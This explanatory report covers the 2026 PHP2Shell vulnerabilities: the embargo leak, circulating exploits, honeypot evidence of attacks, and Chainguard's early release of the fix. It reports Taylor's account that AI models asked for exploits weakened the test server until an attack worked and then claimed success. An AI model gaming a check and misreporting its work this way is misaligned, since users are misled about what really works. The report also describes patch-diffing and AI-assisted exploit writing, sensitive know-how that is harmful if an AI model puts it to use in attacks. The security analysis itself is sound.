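This is why some accounts place the leak two days before the release and others one day before. watchTowr's statement and the Foundation's account both support 22 October as the original release date, and The Hacker News gives the same date. The Foundation counts from that date when it says that the coordination worked until two days ahead of the target. Poireault counts from the revised date, 21 October, and describes it as the scheduled disclosure date all along. Poireault contrasts PHP's schedule with the 22 October date in petecooper's post, which implies that petecooper got the date wrong.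 The date in the post became wrong only when PHP changed the schedule in response to the leak.

Accounts also differ on the day the rumours began. The Foundation says Tuesday, while Greig, writing on Wednesday 21 October, says "two days ago", which would be Monday. Greig was summarising the Foundation's statement, in which "2 days ahead" means two days before the planned release on Thursday, and probably counted back from the article's publication date instead. The rumours may still have begun earlier, given the reports of several leakers, but all the posts with known times are from Tuesday afternoon or later.

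## The deleted Calif video and the exploits shared online

Around 20:00 UTC on 20 October, five hours after the CVE identifiers began circulating, Calif mistakenly published a video of its own proof of concept. According to Constantin, the video showed the attack working against "real targets". Greig reports that it also revealed more details about the flaws. Calif deleted the video, but copies kept circulating.

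### What the video showed and how it spread

The identifiers had come with no technical information, so the video gave outsiders their first look at the attack itself. A recording like this can show that an attack works from start to finish, which programs it works against and roughly how long it takes. That helps viewers decide which setups to study and which ideas to drop, but they still have to find the flaw and write the code.

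The phrase "real targets" probably means real software on machines that Calif controlled, rather than other people's websites that it broke into. The firm had built attacks on WordPress and on standard PHP setups, and had shown the security team one running in a container.

Deleting the video did little to stop it from spreading, because anyone who had saved it could repost it. Greig links to a copy on X whose post ID dates it to 23:18 UTC, more than three hours after Calif's original. In *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, the programmer Taylor (2026) counts the exploit video among the reasons the flaws caused such alarm, and recalls that it had an anime girl in it.

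### Calif's account of the week

Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, described the days around the release in a column for the Vietnamese news site VnExpress, *Một tuần 'hack cả thế giới'* ("A week of 'hacking the whole world'", 2026). He recalls the week before publication as extremely tense.

On 16 October, news spread that Calif had broken into the iPhone 18, after someone in the audience at a Paris security conference filmed the demonstration and posted it. Stefan Esser, whose 2004 discovery had guided the PHP audit, was one of three researchers who did the work presented in Paris. On 23 October, Calif broke into another new iPhone on the day Apple began delivering it. The firm prepared the PHP announcement between those two dates. It had no press office, and when the BBC rang after the release, Duong answered the phone and joked that the other two people in charge were asleep from exhaustion.

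An accident is easy to believe under those conditions. Calif also had little to gain from publishing early. It had given *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive, and posting a video on social media two days before the planned date could only weaken it. The PHP Foundation, which had the most cause to complain, called the publication a mistake but accused Chainguard of disregarding other people's work.

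### Whether the video sped up the writing of exploits

The Foundation says the circulating video "accelerated development" of proofs of concept. According to Greig, the Foundation bases this on the additional details the video revealed and on the timing of the purported exploits it was monitoring, which began to circulate on Tuesday evening. One post that Greig links to as an example dates from 00:31 UTC on Wednesday, judging by its ID, which was Tuesday evening in the United States and about four and a half hours after Calif's mistake.

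The order of events fits the Foundation's claim, but two other announcements could also have prompted more people to start writing exploits that evening. watchTowr had confirmed the flaws at 18:26, and PHP's own notice was public by 21:39. Comparing the exploits with the video would show whether they used anything from it, but Greig reports no such comparison.

Separate evidence suggests that people were looking at a relevant part of PHP before the release. The suggestion to switch off one PHP feature was online by 02:13 UTC on Wednesday, more than eleven hours before the fix came out, judging by the ID of a post in which Gina Peter Banyard rejected it as insufficient. Tsai reproduces the post. Barnes notes that the PHP maintainers' advisory, published that afternoon, listed switching off the same feature among its partial mitigations. The suggestion could have come from the video, from an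 insider or from reading PHP's source code. Vincent Schmalbach, a blogger who also recommended switching off the feature before the release, had checked the idea against the source code.

Any head start from the video was short because PHP released the fix about 18 hours after Calif's mistake, and the patch was a far better guide to the flaws than the video. The video may still have helped people who began on Tuesday night and continued with the patch, but nobody has measured that effect.

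### What the circulating exploits could do

*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) quotes the Foundation's statement that PHP's security team had not found a working exploit when it released the fix. The team could examine only what people posted or passed on to it. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all had working attacks that they kept private, and a criminal with one would also have had good reason to keep it private. Amazon's record of an exploitation attempt on 17 October suggests that someone else may have had a working attack before the leak. The statement is therefore weak evidence about what attackers had, although it is good evidence about the code in public circulation.

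Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation checked some of the exploit screenshots spreading on social media. Dusch told Barnes that several of the demonstrations worked only against a specially modified Docker container, and not against the default Docker Hub image that an ordinary user would download.

Taylor reached the same conclusion on 21 October, about ten hours after the flaws became public by Taylor's count. The exploits on the code-sharing site GitHub did not work against an unmodified copy of PHP. Most of them needed a server that already had a different, severe hole, and they attacked through that hole rather than the PHP2Shell flaws. Taylor puts the number of such exploits in the thousands, which may be an exaggeration, since Recorded Future described "several" repositories that day. The people who wrote these exploits could study the patch and still failed, so people working on Tuesday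 night from a rumour and a video are unlikely to have done better.

Taylor blames AI models for the failures, saying that when people asked for an exploit, the model weakened the test server until something worked and then reported success. Taylor's evidence is that so many people made the same strange error, which would be unlikely if each had worked alone. They might also have copied one another, since the code was public. Either way, a model that controls both the attack and the test server can produce a convincing demonstration without having found anything.

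Some claims to have rebuilt the attack with AI are more credible. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, says his company found the flaw by itself on 16 October with a frontier model and a basic prompt, and mentions how little effort it took to find the bug and build an exploit. He made the claim under his own name and his company's, and says some of the findings matched the original report. But a researcher had already told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP, and Chainguard received the full details the next day. In Barnes's summary, Lorenc does not say whether Chainguard built the exploit before or after receiving them.

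Being first could also earn someone credit. The day after the release, the security blogger shellsharks (2026) described on Mastodon "everyone scrambling to produce a working exploit" and a crowd of people claiming some part in the discovery. Someone hoping for attention has little reason to spend another day checking whether the target was fair.

### How to tell a real proof of concept from a staged one

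A screenshot is almost worthless as evidence that an exploit works, because it can show a script printing "success" but not what was running on the other machine. Calif's video was genuine, but viewers would have found it hard to tell from a good fake. The reasons to believe it were Calif's record and the security team's examination of Calif's exploit in August.

The target should be checked first. A real demonstration runs against the official package or image of an exact, named PHP version with ordinary settings. If the author supplies a ready-made test server, the setup files should show what the author changed. If the author added a vulnerable page or switched off a protection without explanation, the result may not apply to anyone else's server. Some changes are legitimate, because some real PHP2Shell attacks depended on a particular application's code. A demonstration against a standard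 copy of WordPress would therefore be fair even though it would fail against PHP alone.

The most useful test is to repeat the demonstration on the fixed version of PHP with everything else unchanged. If the attack still works, it exploits something other than the patched flaw. The tester can catch the trick Taylor described this way without understanding the exploit. False claims were harder to disprove on the night they mattered most because outsiders had no fixed version to compare with before 21 October.

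A crash shows that a bug exists, but not that an attacker can run code, as the 2024 audit had shown. The tester should look directly for an effect on the server that only the attacker's code could have caused. Taylor advises testers to run the script themselves rather than have an AI model do it, because the model may be the source of the error.

Calif recalls that after Esser's discovery in 2004, the only exploits in general circulation were fakes designed to compromise the computers of people who ran them. Anyone testing unknown exploit code should use an isolated machine that holds nothing of value. Most site operators did not need to test the exploits, because the maintainers had confirmed the flaws and the right response was to install the fix whether or not a particular script worked.

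### How fast AI turns a hint or a patch into an exploit

The companies in the embargo had planned for exploits to follow the patch almost immediately. Taylor reports that a member of PHP's core team expected the first ones within 15 minutes. In the cases from 2026, the time between patch and exploit varied widely.

| Starting point | Who | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit guided by Esser's earlier work | Calif | First discovery in about 2 days; reported an attack after 12 | The PHP Foundation, Calif |
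| Word that something was coming in PHP | Chainguard | Found the flaw the same night, by its own account | Barnes |
| The leaked identifiers and Calif's video | The public | The security team identified no functional exploit before the release | Greig |
| The PHP2Shell patch | The public | Taylor found no working public exploit after about 10 hours | Taylor |
| The July patch for WordPress's wp2shell flaws | The public | Proof-of-concept tools within hours | Elastic |

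Much of the difference is explained by how hard PHP2Shell is to exploit. The wp2shell flaws were in WordPress's own code, whereas PHP2Shell involves corrupted memory, which an attacker has to arrange precisely before the corruption becomes useful. Whittaker thinks this probably held back most attackers, and admits to having expected a wave of mass break-ins that did not come at first. Taylor compares PHP2Shell with older flaws such as Heartbleed, Shellshock and Log4Shell, which an attacker could exploit with a single short message. Automated attacks on those flaws began within hours of the news, and people wrote them by hand, before anyone had a capable AI model. Many people who had such models struggled to exploit PHP2Shell.

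Taylor goes too far in treating the lack of a public exploit as proof that AI had not levelled the field. Ten hours is a short time, and the people best able to write an exploit were the least likely to post it. By 30 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA was warning that attackers were exploiting the flaws, according to International Business Times' *Hackers are exploiting PHP2Shell flaws before organizations can patch* (2026). So at least some attackers had a usable method within nine days of the patch, though Amazon's earlier record makes it unclear whether they got it from the patch.

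Skill and access also separated those who succeeded from those who did not. Krazit reports that the Patch the Planet programme gave participants access to OpenAI cybersecurity models that most people could not use. Calif also had Esser's experience, but its first study of PHP in 2026, which looked for remnants of an older type of bug, found nothing that an attacker could exploit by default. The researchers got their quick result in August after they changed the question, so the two days in the table leave out much of the work that made that result possible.

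Dusch still believes that people can now turn a patch, or even a compiled program, into an exploit much faster than before. Attackers can compare a fixed package with the old version even if the distributor ships it without source code. Dusch, whose job at the Foundation is to apply AI to security, also told Barnes that the researchers the Foundation works with use AI to improve their own work and "not to just offload your thinking to the machine". The failed exploits support that distinction, since a novice with a model could produce a convincing screenshot in the night or two that an expert with a strong model might need to find the flaw from a hint.

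## Evidence of attacks before and after the patch

Companies that record the traffic reaching websites and decoy servers provide better evidence of real attacks than the exploits people posted online. They recorded one apparent attack on 17 October, three days before the leak, and thousands in the hours before the release. The earliest reported break-ins came after the patch.

### Scanning, probing, attempting and succeeding

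News reports used the word "exploitation" for several different activities. An attacker may first scan the internet for servers that run PHP, then probe a particular server by sending requests to find out whether it might have the flaw. The attacker may then attempt to run code on the server, and the attempt succeeds only if the code runs.

Probes for PHP2Shell are hard to distinguish from exploitation attempts. An attack begins with a request that makes PHP fail at a bad moment, and someone only checking whether a server is vulnerable may send the same request. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) explains that this request contains no commands for a defender to recognise. The attacker uses its size and structure to rearrange PHP's memory, and needs further requests to take over the server. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) describes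 the first traffic as both "exploitation attempts" and "probing".

Much of the evidence comes from honeypots, which are decoy servers with no real users. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact one, so most requests it receives are suspicious. The owner can also store these requests and search them later for a pattern that nobody knew about at the time.

The security company OffSeq runs simple honeypots that imitate PHP servers without running the vulnerable code, so they can record attempts to exploit PHP2Shell but not successful break-ins. A honeypot running real, unpatched PHP can record a break-in, but only if the attack works on its configuration. Neither kind records attacks on other servers, so an attacker who chooses a few valuable targets may never appear in the data.

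Cloudflare sits in front of real websites, so it sees attacks on them. It counts the requests that match its filter rules. Blocked requests never reach PHP, so the count doesn't show how many attacks would have worked.

### Amazon's record from 17 October

CJ Moses reports on the AWS Security Blog that MadPot, Amazon's worldwide network of honeypots, recorded a PHP2Shell exploitation attempt on 17 October. The attempt came from an address linked to a commercial anonymization network, a service that hides its users' real addresses. The CVE identifiers did not begin circulating until 20 October, so the public leak could not have prompted the attempt.

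Amazon probably found the attempt by searching old records, because Moses describes it as "dating to" 17 October and the public announcement came after the patch. Amazon's cloud business was among the companies that prepared protections during the embargo, so its staff could have known what to look for. It is unclear whether they searched before or after the release.

Amazon could not determine whether the attempt would have worked against real systems, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026). Under Amazon's classification, it was an attempt, the third stage. It could still have been a probe, since the two can look the same in honeypot data.

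*PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon suspects the sender was a malicious attacker because they used an anonymous address. The company does not know how the sender learned of the flaw.

That evidence does not rule out a researcher's test, because researchers also use anonymization services, for example to measure how many servers have a flaw. More people were also learning about the vulnerabilities that weekend. Barnes recounts that Chainguard received the full details on 17 October and then helped test the fixes, though nothing connects Chainguard to the request. But a careful tester would have used their own server rather than a stranger's, as the sender did. A malicious sender therefore seems somewhat more likely, either someone who had heard about the flaw from an insider or someone who had found it independently.

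Mass attacks before the leak seem unlikely, based on two sets of records. Moses mentions only one attempt in the whole MadPot network. OffSeq searched its records for a request field used in the main attack technique and found no examples in the six weeks before 20 October, though its fleet is small and this result would mean little alone. The two records cannot exclude attacks on a few chosen targets.

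### The night before the release

OffSeq recorded its first suspicious request at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, about two hours after Calif published its video by mistake. The request was unusually large, which fits one way of running PHP out of memory, but OffSeq has less confidence in this match because the request lacked the field it had searched for. The first request to contain that field reached OffSeq's honeypots at 16:21 UTC on 21 October, after the patch was out.

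Amazon has stronger evidence from the same night. Poireault reports that exploits reached MadPot from about 02:00 until 08:00 UTC on 21 October. The requests differed and came through different anonymization services, so Amazon concluded that several attackers were involved. Amazon also could not tell whether any of these attempts would have worked.

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company saw "thousands of attempts to exploit" the flaws in the ten hours before the release. *PHP2Shell and Docker* (Kubisz, 2026) says Cloudflare also reported on 21 October that attackers were changing their requests to get past its rules. People do this to reach the server behind the filter, so at least some of the traffic went beyond scanning for PHP. Some of the people changing their requests may have been researchers testing the filters.

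Vendors in the embargo group exchanged reports the same night, and two people who knew about the reports disagree about what they showed. Chainguard's Dan Lorenc says that by Tuesday night several vendors had confirmed seeing exploits in the wild, which he later gave as a reason for releasing the company's fix early. Nils Adermann, the PHP Foundation board member who wrote its statement about the release, called the claim about exploits false. "There were no confirmed exploits," he replied, adding that the reports on the group's Slack channel described "people probing, trying to exploit".

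Adermann describes both probing of servers and attempts to exploit them, which go further. If Lorenc meant that vendors had seen attempts, the two accounts largely agree. No public evidence supports him if he meant that attackers had broken into servers, and Adermann says that nobody had reported a successful attack even by the time of the release.

The vendors may have been discussing some of the requests that Amazon later described, the first of which arrived at 02:00 UTC (22:00 on Tuesday in New York). But the Slack messages are not public, so outsiders cannot check what each vendor reported or how it classified the traffic.

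### Attack traffic after the release

Attack traffic rose sharply once the patch was out. The table combines Prince's figures for Cloudflare with later counts from the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab, reported in SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Prince posted the last of the Cloudflare figures on X at about 01:26 UTC on 22 October, judging by the post's ID. The Delft lab uses honeypots and a network telescope, which records all traffic sent to a block of unused internet addresses.

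| Period | Observer | Recorded traffic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 hours before the release on 21 October | Cloudflare | Thousands of attempts | Poireault |
| The first 45 minutes after it | Cloudflare | Tens of thousands | Poireault |
| The first two hours | Cloudflare | Hundreds of thousands | Poireault |
| By about 01:26 UTC on 22 October | Cloudflare | Millions | Poireault |
| By the morning of 26 October | Delft lab | More than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries | SC Media UK |
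| The busiest hour, on the morning of 26 October | Delft lab | More than 5,100 requests | SC Media UK |

Prince gave only rough magnitudes, but the jump at the release is too large to be explained by imprecise wording. "Thousands" over ten hours means fewer than about 1,000 an hour, while even 10,000 in 45 minutes is more than 13,000 an hour. Such a surge is normal after a serious flaw becomes public. Moses reports that attackers also began trying to exploit React2Shell within hours of its disclosure in December 2025.

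Cloudflare's and the Delft lab's totals cannot be compared, because Cloudflare filters traffic for a large number of real sites while the lab watches its own decoys and empty addresses. Neither total shows the number of attackers. For example, one address sent OffSeq 269 requests in about two minutes, trying different sizes.

In the Delft data, 171 of the addresses had gone beyond probing and were sending code or programs that install malware. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs thought this probably meant that someone had "something that they think is working". That inference is reasonable, but the attackers' confidence is poor evidence that their exploits worked, because Taylor had found many people on GitHub who had convinced themselves that broken exploits worked.

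### The first confirmed successes

Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded working attacks on a honeypot that ran real PHP. SC Media UK reports that attackers obtained 35 shells, which let them run commands on the machine. Karimi could match each request to a shell that the Apache web server then started, which is much stronger evidence of a successful attack than a suspicious request alone.

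Karimi had made the honeypot easy to attack. It ran the unpatched PHP 8.4.26 under mod_php, with a single worker process. The stale-pointer flaw requires two requests to reach the same worker, which is hard to arrange on an ordinary server with many workers. Karimi's result shows that strangers on the internet had working exploits by 26 October, but not that they would work on most websites.

Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, had a stronger exploit that it kept private. Its chief executive, Dan Guido, called it "production-grade" and said it worked on busy servers with several workers and normal memory limits, under both mod_php and PHP-FPM. It also bypassed ASLR, which places a program's data at unpredictable addresses. Guido's account shows that a skilled team could build such an exploit within days of the patch, but not that any attacker had done so.

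On 23 October, Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, linked an attack on a European government agency to an application vulnerable to PHP2Shell. It withdrew the statement two days later because it could not confirm that the attackers had got in through either PHP2Shell flaw. As of the afternoon of 26 October, SC Media UK knew of no public report of a successful attack on an organisation. Jake Knott of watchTowr gave a firm "No" when asked whether "reliable, indiscriminate exploitation" was happening.

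Greig (2026) writes in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful exploitations by 28 October. GreyNoise runs a large network of honeypots, so these were probably attacks on its own decoys.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in the same week and gave federal agencies until 29 October to install patches. Kubisz had checked the catalogue on 21 October and found neither flaw in it. CISA counts attempted attacks as well as successful ones, so the listing does not prove that CISA knew of a victim.

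### Break-ins through network firewalls

The Israeli security company Dream published the most detailed report of real victims after finding the attackers' tools and logs. It describes a campaign against network firewalls, devices that control which traffic may enter an organisation's network. The administrators' web page on these firewalls ran on PHP 8.0.30, an end-of-life version.

According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), the attackers first used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find about 19,000 firewalls with exposed administration pages. They scanned these, and about 5,000 returned a version number. They kept only devices in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea that ran a suitable version, which left 240 targets. An automated program then attacked each one.

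PHP2Shell gave the attackers only limited permissions on a firewall. They used a second flaw, in the Linux kernel, to gain full control. They then installed a web shell, a small page that let them send commands later. Greig reports that most of the attacks took place on 23 and 24 October, two to three days after PHP released the fix.

The Hacker News gives Dream's count as 25 compromised servers, three of them in an environment affiliated with the US government, but Kfir Fleischer, Dream's vice president of cyber research, told Greig about 24 firewalls, two of them government-related. By either count, the attackers broke into about a tenth of their 240 targets. That rate cannot be applied to websites, because the attackers built their exploit for one product and chose devices that matched it.

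On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attackers only installed the web shell. They concentrated on the other two, which were government-related. One of these crashed and never came back online. The attackers obtained account credentials and a full list of users and groups from the organisation's internal network, but Dream could not determine how far the intrusion went.

Dream did not name the manufacturer. Fadilpašić (2026) writes in *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* that the devices appear to be Palo Alto Networks firewalls running outdated software. That fits CIRCL's list of affected products, which includes the company's PAN-OS operating system.

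The evidence for these break-ins is good, though it comes from one company. A log written by an attacker's script might record a false success, but Fleischer says the attackers also ran a command through the web shell to check that they had full control, and the logs record the result. CISA declined to comment on the report.

Dream suspects a Chinese group because the attackers used the Chinese language, Chinese tools and Chinese AI models. Anyone can obtain these tools, so they are weak evidence of who the attackers were. Marcus Hutchins of the security firm Expel nevertheless thought the campaign looked like the work of a known Chinese group that attacks such devices.

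AI may have helped the attackers adapt their exploit. Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code installed on their system, along with a hacking tool set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. Dream also took the consistent style of nearly 40 scripts as a sign of AI use. This evidence doesn't show how much of the exploit a model wrote.

### Whether the leak led to any attacks

The leak probably caused some of the attempts on the night before the release. Amazon recorded one attempt on 17 October, then several different exploits within hours of the leak. But the timing does not show which of the day's disclosures prompted these attempts, and the same is true of the exploits that people posted online that evening.

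Chainguard released its fix at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, so the fix cannot explain the exploits that Amazon saw at 02:00. It could explain part of Cloudflare's traffic, because about six of the ten hours Prince described came after the release. Prince gave only one figure for the whole period, so we cannot tell whether attempts increased once attackers could study the fix.

No public evidence connects the leak to a successful attack. The firewall attackers might have started work on the night of 20 October, but most of their known attacks came at least a day and a half after the patch, so they could have worked from the patch rather than the leak.

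Someone may still have broken into a server before the release without anyone noticing. On mod_php, an attack can begin before the website's code runs, so the site's own logs may contain no trace of it. Karimi could prove the break-ins because the honeypot recorded both the network traffic and the programs that Apache started. Few ordinary websites keep both records, and an operator who found a web shell weeks later might not know when the attacker had installed it or which flaw they had used.

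## Chainguard's release of the fix before the agreed time

At 07:41 UTC on 21 October, Chainguard published container images that contained the PHP fix. PHP released the fix itself about six hours later, at 13:40 according to EconoTimes.

Chainguard supplies ready-made container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Like other distributors, it had the patch in advance. It knew the agreed time and decided to release the fix early, whereas petecooper claimed not to have known about the embargo and Calif published its video by accident. In the statement Greig quotes, the PHP Foundation complained that Chainguard's early release "disregarded weeks of work by many parties".

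### What the images revealed

Tuesday's leaks revealed to attackers that PHP had two critical flaws and showed them a working attack. Chainguard's images contained the fix itself, though as compiled machine code rather than the C code that PHP's developers write.

An attacker could download the new image and an older one, extract PHP from each and compare the two copies with a tool that pairs up their functions (the small units of code that make up a program). The tool matches functions by features such as how they branch and which other functions they call. Most functions that the developers did not change will match, so the attacker can concentrate on the rest. Because the source code of older PHP versions is public, the attacker can look up the readable version of each changed function and work out what the new machine code adds. For example, added code that fills a block of memory with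 zeros before PHP uses it, or clears a stored address after a fatal error, would suggest what goes wrong without it.

The fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, according to *PHP2Shell: The Patch Is the Starting Gun* (Pearlman, 2026). Its size made the comparison harder, even if some of the new lines are tests that never reach the compiled program. But it also made the pattern easier to recognise, because the developers were correcting one kind of mistake in many places and an attacker would keep seeing similar additions.

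To exploit the flaw, an attacker who has made the comparison still has to find a request that makes PHP fail at one of the repaired points, and then arrange memory so that the failure becomes useful.

AI may shorten this work. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, describes how people point AI agents at a codebase as soon as they hear of a security patch. The agents search the changes for one that looks like a security fix, then use it to identify the flaw and write an exploit. Silcock, a programmer who disclaims security expertise, suggests assuming that exploits may be circulating from the moment a vendor announces a patch.

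That was too pessimistic about most attackers in the case of PHP2Shell. About ten hours after the official release, when everyone had the source code, Taylor found no working public exploit, so six hours with only the compiled version were probably too few for anyone but an expert. Even an expert might not have finished by 13:40, but would still have had a six-hour head start. Someone who needed two days to build an exploit could have started using it on Friday morning instead of Friday afternoon, while many sites were still unpatched.

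### Who could use the early fix

A running server gets the fix only when a person or an automated system fetches the new image and restarts the site from it. At 07:41 UTC it was 09:41 in Paris, 03:41 in New York and 00:41 in California. European users of Chainguard's images could update during the working day, but most Americans would have needed automation or staff on a night shift.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, stresses that the company made the builds public, not just available to its customers. But few outsiders could have benefited, because they would have had to hear about the images, replace their usual version of PHP with Chainguard's, and check that their site still worked, all in one morning. Their usual distributors were still packaging the fix.

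Most PHP users therefore had no fix from their normal source during those hours, while attackers could study the one Chainguard had released. Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation told Barnes that claiming to work on security is "a rough sell" for anyone who leaves most users exposed.

Suppose a share *c* of PHP servers installs the early fix at once. An unpatched server has a small chance *r* of a break-in during the six hours if the fix stays secret, and a chance *s* if it is public. The early release prevents break-ins on *c* × *r* of all servers and causes them on (1 − *c*) × (*s* − *r*), so it does more good than harm only if *s* is below *r* / (1 − *c*). If 1% of servers updated early, the release would do net harm once it raised the risk to the others by slightly more than 1% of *r*.

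The 1% is an invented figure, but Chainguard would have needed a very large share of PHP users to change the result. Its decision therefore makes sense for the web as a whole only if attackers learned almost nothing useful from the images. Lorenc's defence depends on showing that attackers already knew enough.

### Lorenc's account

Chainguard did not respond when Greig asked for comment. Lorenc gave his side in a LinkedIn post, which Barnes summarised on 22 October.

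Lorenc says one of the original researchers told Chainguard on Friday 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard searched for it with its own tools and one of the most capable AI models available. It gave the model only a basic prompt to find bad vulnerabilities in PHP, and found the same issue. On Saturday the company received the full details, confirmed that some of its findings matched the original report, and helped test the fixes.

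Lorenc says news started to leak on Monday and Tuesday, which somewhat supports the idea that rumours began before Tuesday afternoon's posts. On Tuesday night, after the vendors reported exploits and he spoke with several other researchers on a video call, he decided to ship the fixed builds.

Lorenc says Chainguard released the fix early because it had found and exploited the bug with little effort, much of the news about the fixes had already leaked, and attackers appeared to be using the flaws.

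Chainguard's discovery is a rough test of what an attacker could do with a rumour. On Friday, the company knew less than anyone who read petecooper's post four days later. If Chainguard needed only one night and a basic prompt to find the flaw, capable attackers could have found it by Wednesday morning without Chainguard's images. Whittaker suggests that the early attackers either stole the details or found the bugs independently, and Chainguard's experience makes independent discovery easier to believe.

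But Chainguard may have had an easier task than an attacker. Only some of its findings matched the report, and on Saturday people who already knew about the vulnerabilities told it which ones. An attacker with the same list would have had to test each finding. Finding the bug also takes much less work than exploiting it, and Chainguard may have built its exploit only after it received the details.

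Chainguard was still bound by the embargo after its discovery, because it had since accepted the full report and the patch in confidence. A company that finds a flaw on its own, without receiving such a report, can argue that it has no duty to keep the flaw secret. The Foundation says the images contained the patch that Chainguard had been given.

### Adermann's reply

Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation replied under Lorenc's post that it misrepresented events. He objected mainly to the third reason, saying that vendors had reported only probing and attempts.

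On the second reason, the leaks, Adermann said that the group had repeatedly reviewed the embargo as new information came in. The others had therefore also considered the leaks, and had kept to Wednesday afternoon. Barnes reports no reply from Adermann to the first reason, that the flaw was easy to find. The Foundation's evidence does little to rebut that reason, because it covers only exploits that people shared.

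Lorenc and Adermann also disagree about who knew of the decision. Lorenc says he notified the group immediately, while Adermann says Chainguard acted "unilaterally without any communication with the PHP team". Barnes points out that neither says exactly who received a message, or when.

Both statements could be true if Lorenc wrote to the vendors' shared channel and nobody contacted the PHP team directly. Adermann may also have meant that Chainguard decided without consulting the team, which a later message would not contradict. The timing matters more than the wording, because advance warning would have let the PHP team object or ask other distributors how soon they could be ready. Midnight in New York was 04:00 UTC, so a message sent on Tuesday night there would have given the group at least three and a half hours' warning. A message sent at publication would have left the team no choice.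 The message would probably settle the matter, but neither side has quoted it.

Lorenc apologised to the PHP Foundation and the maintainers, whom he praised for doing "an amazing job", but continued to defend his decision. "I'm sorry that my decision led to even more stress for them," he wrote.

### Whether the rules allowed it

Lorenc says coordinated disclosure guidelines allow early release once there is evidence of exploits in the wild. The principle is sound, because keeping a vulnerability secret doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who already has the exploit. In its notice of 20 October, PHP's security team had reserved the right to release early on similar grounds.

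The team did not say that each distributor could choose its own release time, and Adermann's description of repeated reviews suggests that the group treated the timing as a shared decision. Lorenc's argument is therefore a much better reason to ask for an earlier release than to make one alone.

The distinction matters because an embargo that any member can end will last only until the most alarmed member ends it. Suppose each of 100 vendors has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the embargo should end. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Vendors who read the same reports will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure, but a joint decision would still be far safer.

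It is less clear what counts as evidence of exploitation. Barnes argues that if probing were enough, no embargo could survive, because someone is always probing. That is true of general scans for PHP servers, but less true of requests that match a secret flaw. OffSeq had found no such requests in its records for the six weeks before the leak. A sudden run of them would be a good reason to reconsider the agreed date, even if none had worked, but it would not show that attackers already knew so much that publishing the fix was harmless.

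### Whether Chainguard was right

In Chainguard's favour, its staff had seen how quickly a model could find the flaw, and they believed attackers had exploits. They also had a finished fix, and holding it back for the sake of other distributors' schedules would have left their own users open to attack. The different exploits that Amazon recorded that night suggest the alarm was reasonable, whether or not those exploits would have worked.

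A distributor could not easily have offered its users a workaround instead of the fix, because advice to switch off a particular feature would have told attackers where to look. Fastly, one of the companies that prepared protections during the embargo, warns in *PHP2Shell: Why Coordinated Disclosure Matters* that premature mitigations can expose vulnerabilities.

The case against Chainguard is that the official release was only hours away, and the group had already brought it forward because of the leak. Nearly 100 vendors were withholding the fix so that no vendor's users would be left without it. Chainguard's early release gave a small share of PHP users the fix a few hours sooner, but it also gave attackers a copy while everyone else waited.

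The strength of each side's argument depends on how hard the flaw was to exploit. If attackers could build an exploit from the rumour alone, the images revealed little and Chainguard was right to protect whomever it could. If they could not build one within hours even with the patch, the release did little harm, but there was also little urgency. The Foundation's complaint is strongest if attackers could build an exploit from the fix but not from the rumour, which was probably true of some skilled attackers.

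Chainguard's early release was a mistake, but it probably did little harm. Nobody has publicly traced a break-in to the company's images, and Whittaker judges that the embargo "largely held". The firewall attackers Dream described mostly struck two to three days later, so six hours probably made little difference to them.

The effect on trust may last longer. Lorenc says Chainguard has been working through hundreds of disclosures a day for three months, and calls this "the new normal for the industry". A company handling that many will often see worrying reports before an agreed date. If maintainers expect Chainguard to act on those reports on its own, they have a reason to send it the next patch later, which would leave its users less protected on release day.

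## How the patch reached distributions, containers and old PHP versions

PHP's developers released the fix on 21 October in a new version of each of the four branches they still supported: 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35. They also included it in 8.6.0 RC4, a test version of the next branch. Support for PHP 8.2 was due to end on 31 December, so anyone who updated to 8.2.35 would have to move to a newer branch by then to keep receiving fixes.

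Reports of the release time differ by up to 18 minutes. *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* (Rijo, 2026) gives 13:30 UTC, *PHP CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619* (Geniar, 2026) gives about 13:35, and *How to Fix PHP2Shell (CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619)* (A'râbi, 2026) gives 13:48. *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Across European Public Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a joint statement by ENISA that gives 13:40. The other signatories were probably the European Commission, CERT-EU, Europol's cybercrime centre and the EU's network of national response teams, which the article names alongside ENISA. The four times may refer to different steps, since PHP had to publish source files, Windows builds, release notes and advisories.

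### From source code to a package

Volker Dusch told Barnes that the PHP project ships source code. A server can't run that code until someone compiles it for a particular operating system and processor.

Distributors do this for every operating system release and processor type they support. They then sign the packages, so that servers can check where they came from, and list them in an index. Download servers called mirrors copy this index. Until an operator's server reads the updated index, the usual update command installs nothing new, and an operator who doesn't check the version may think the server is already safe.

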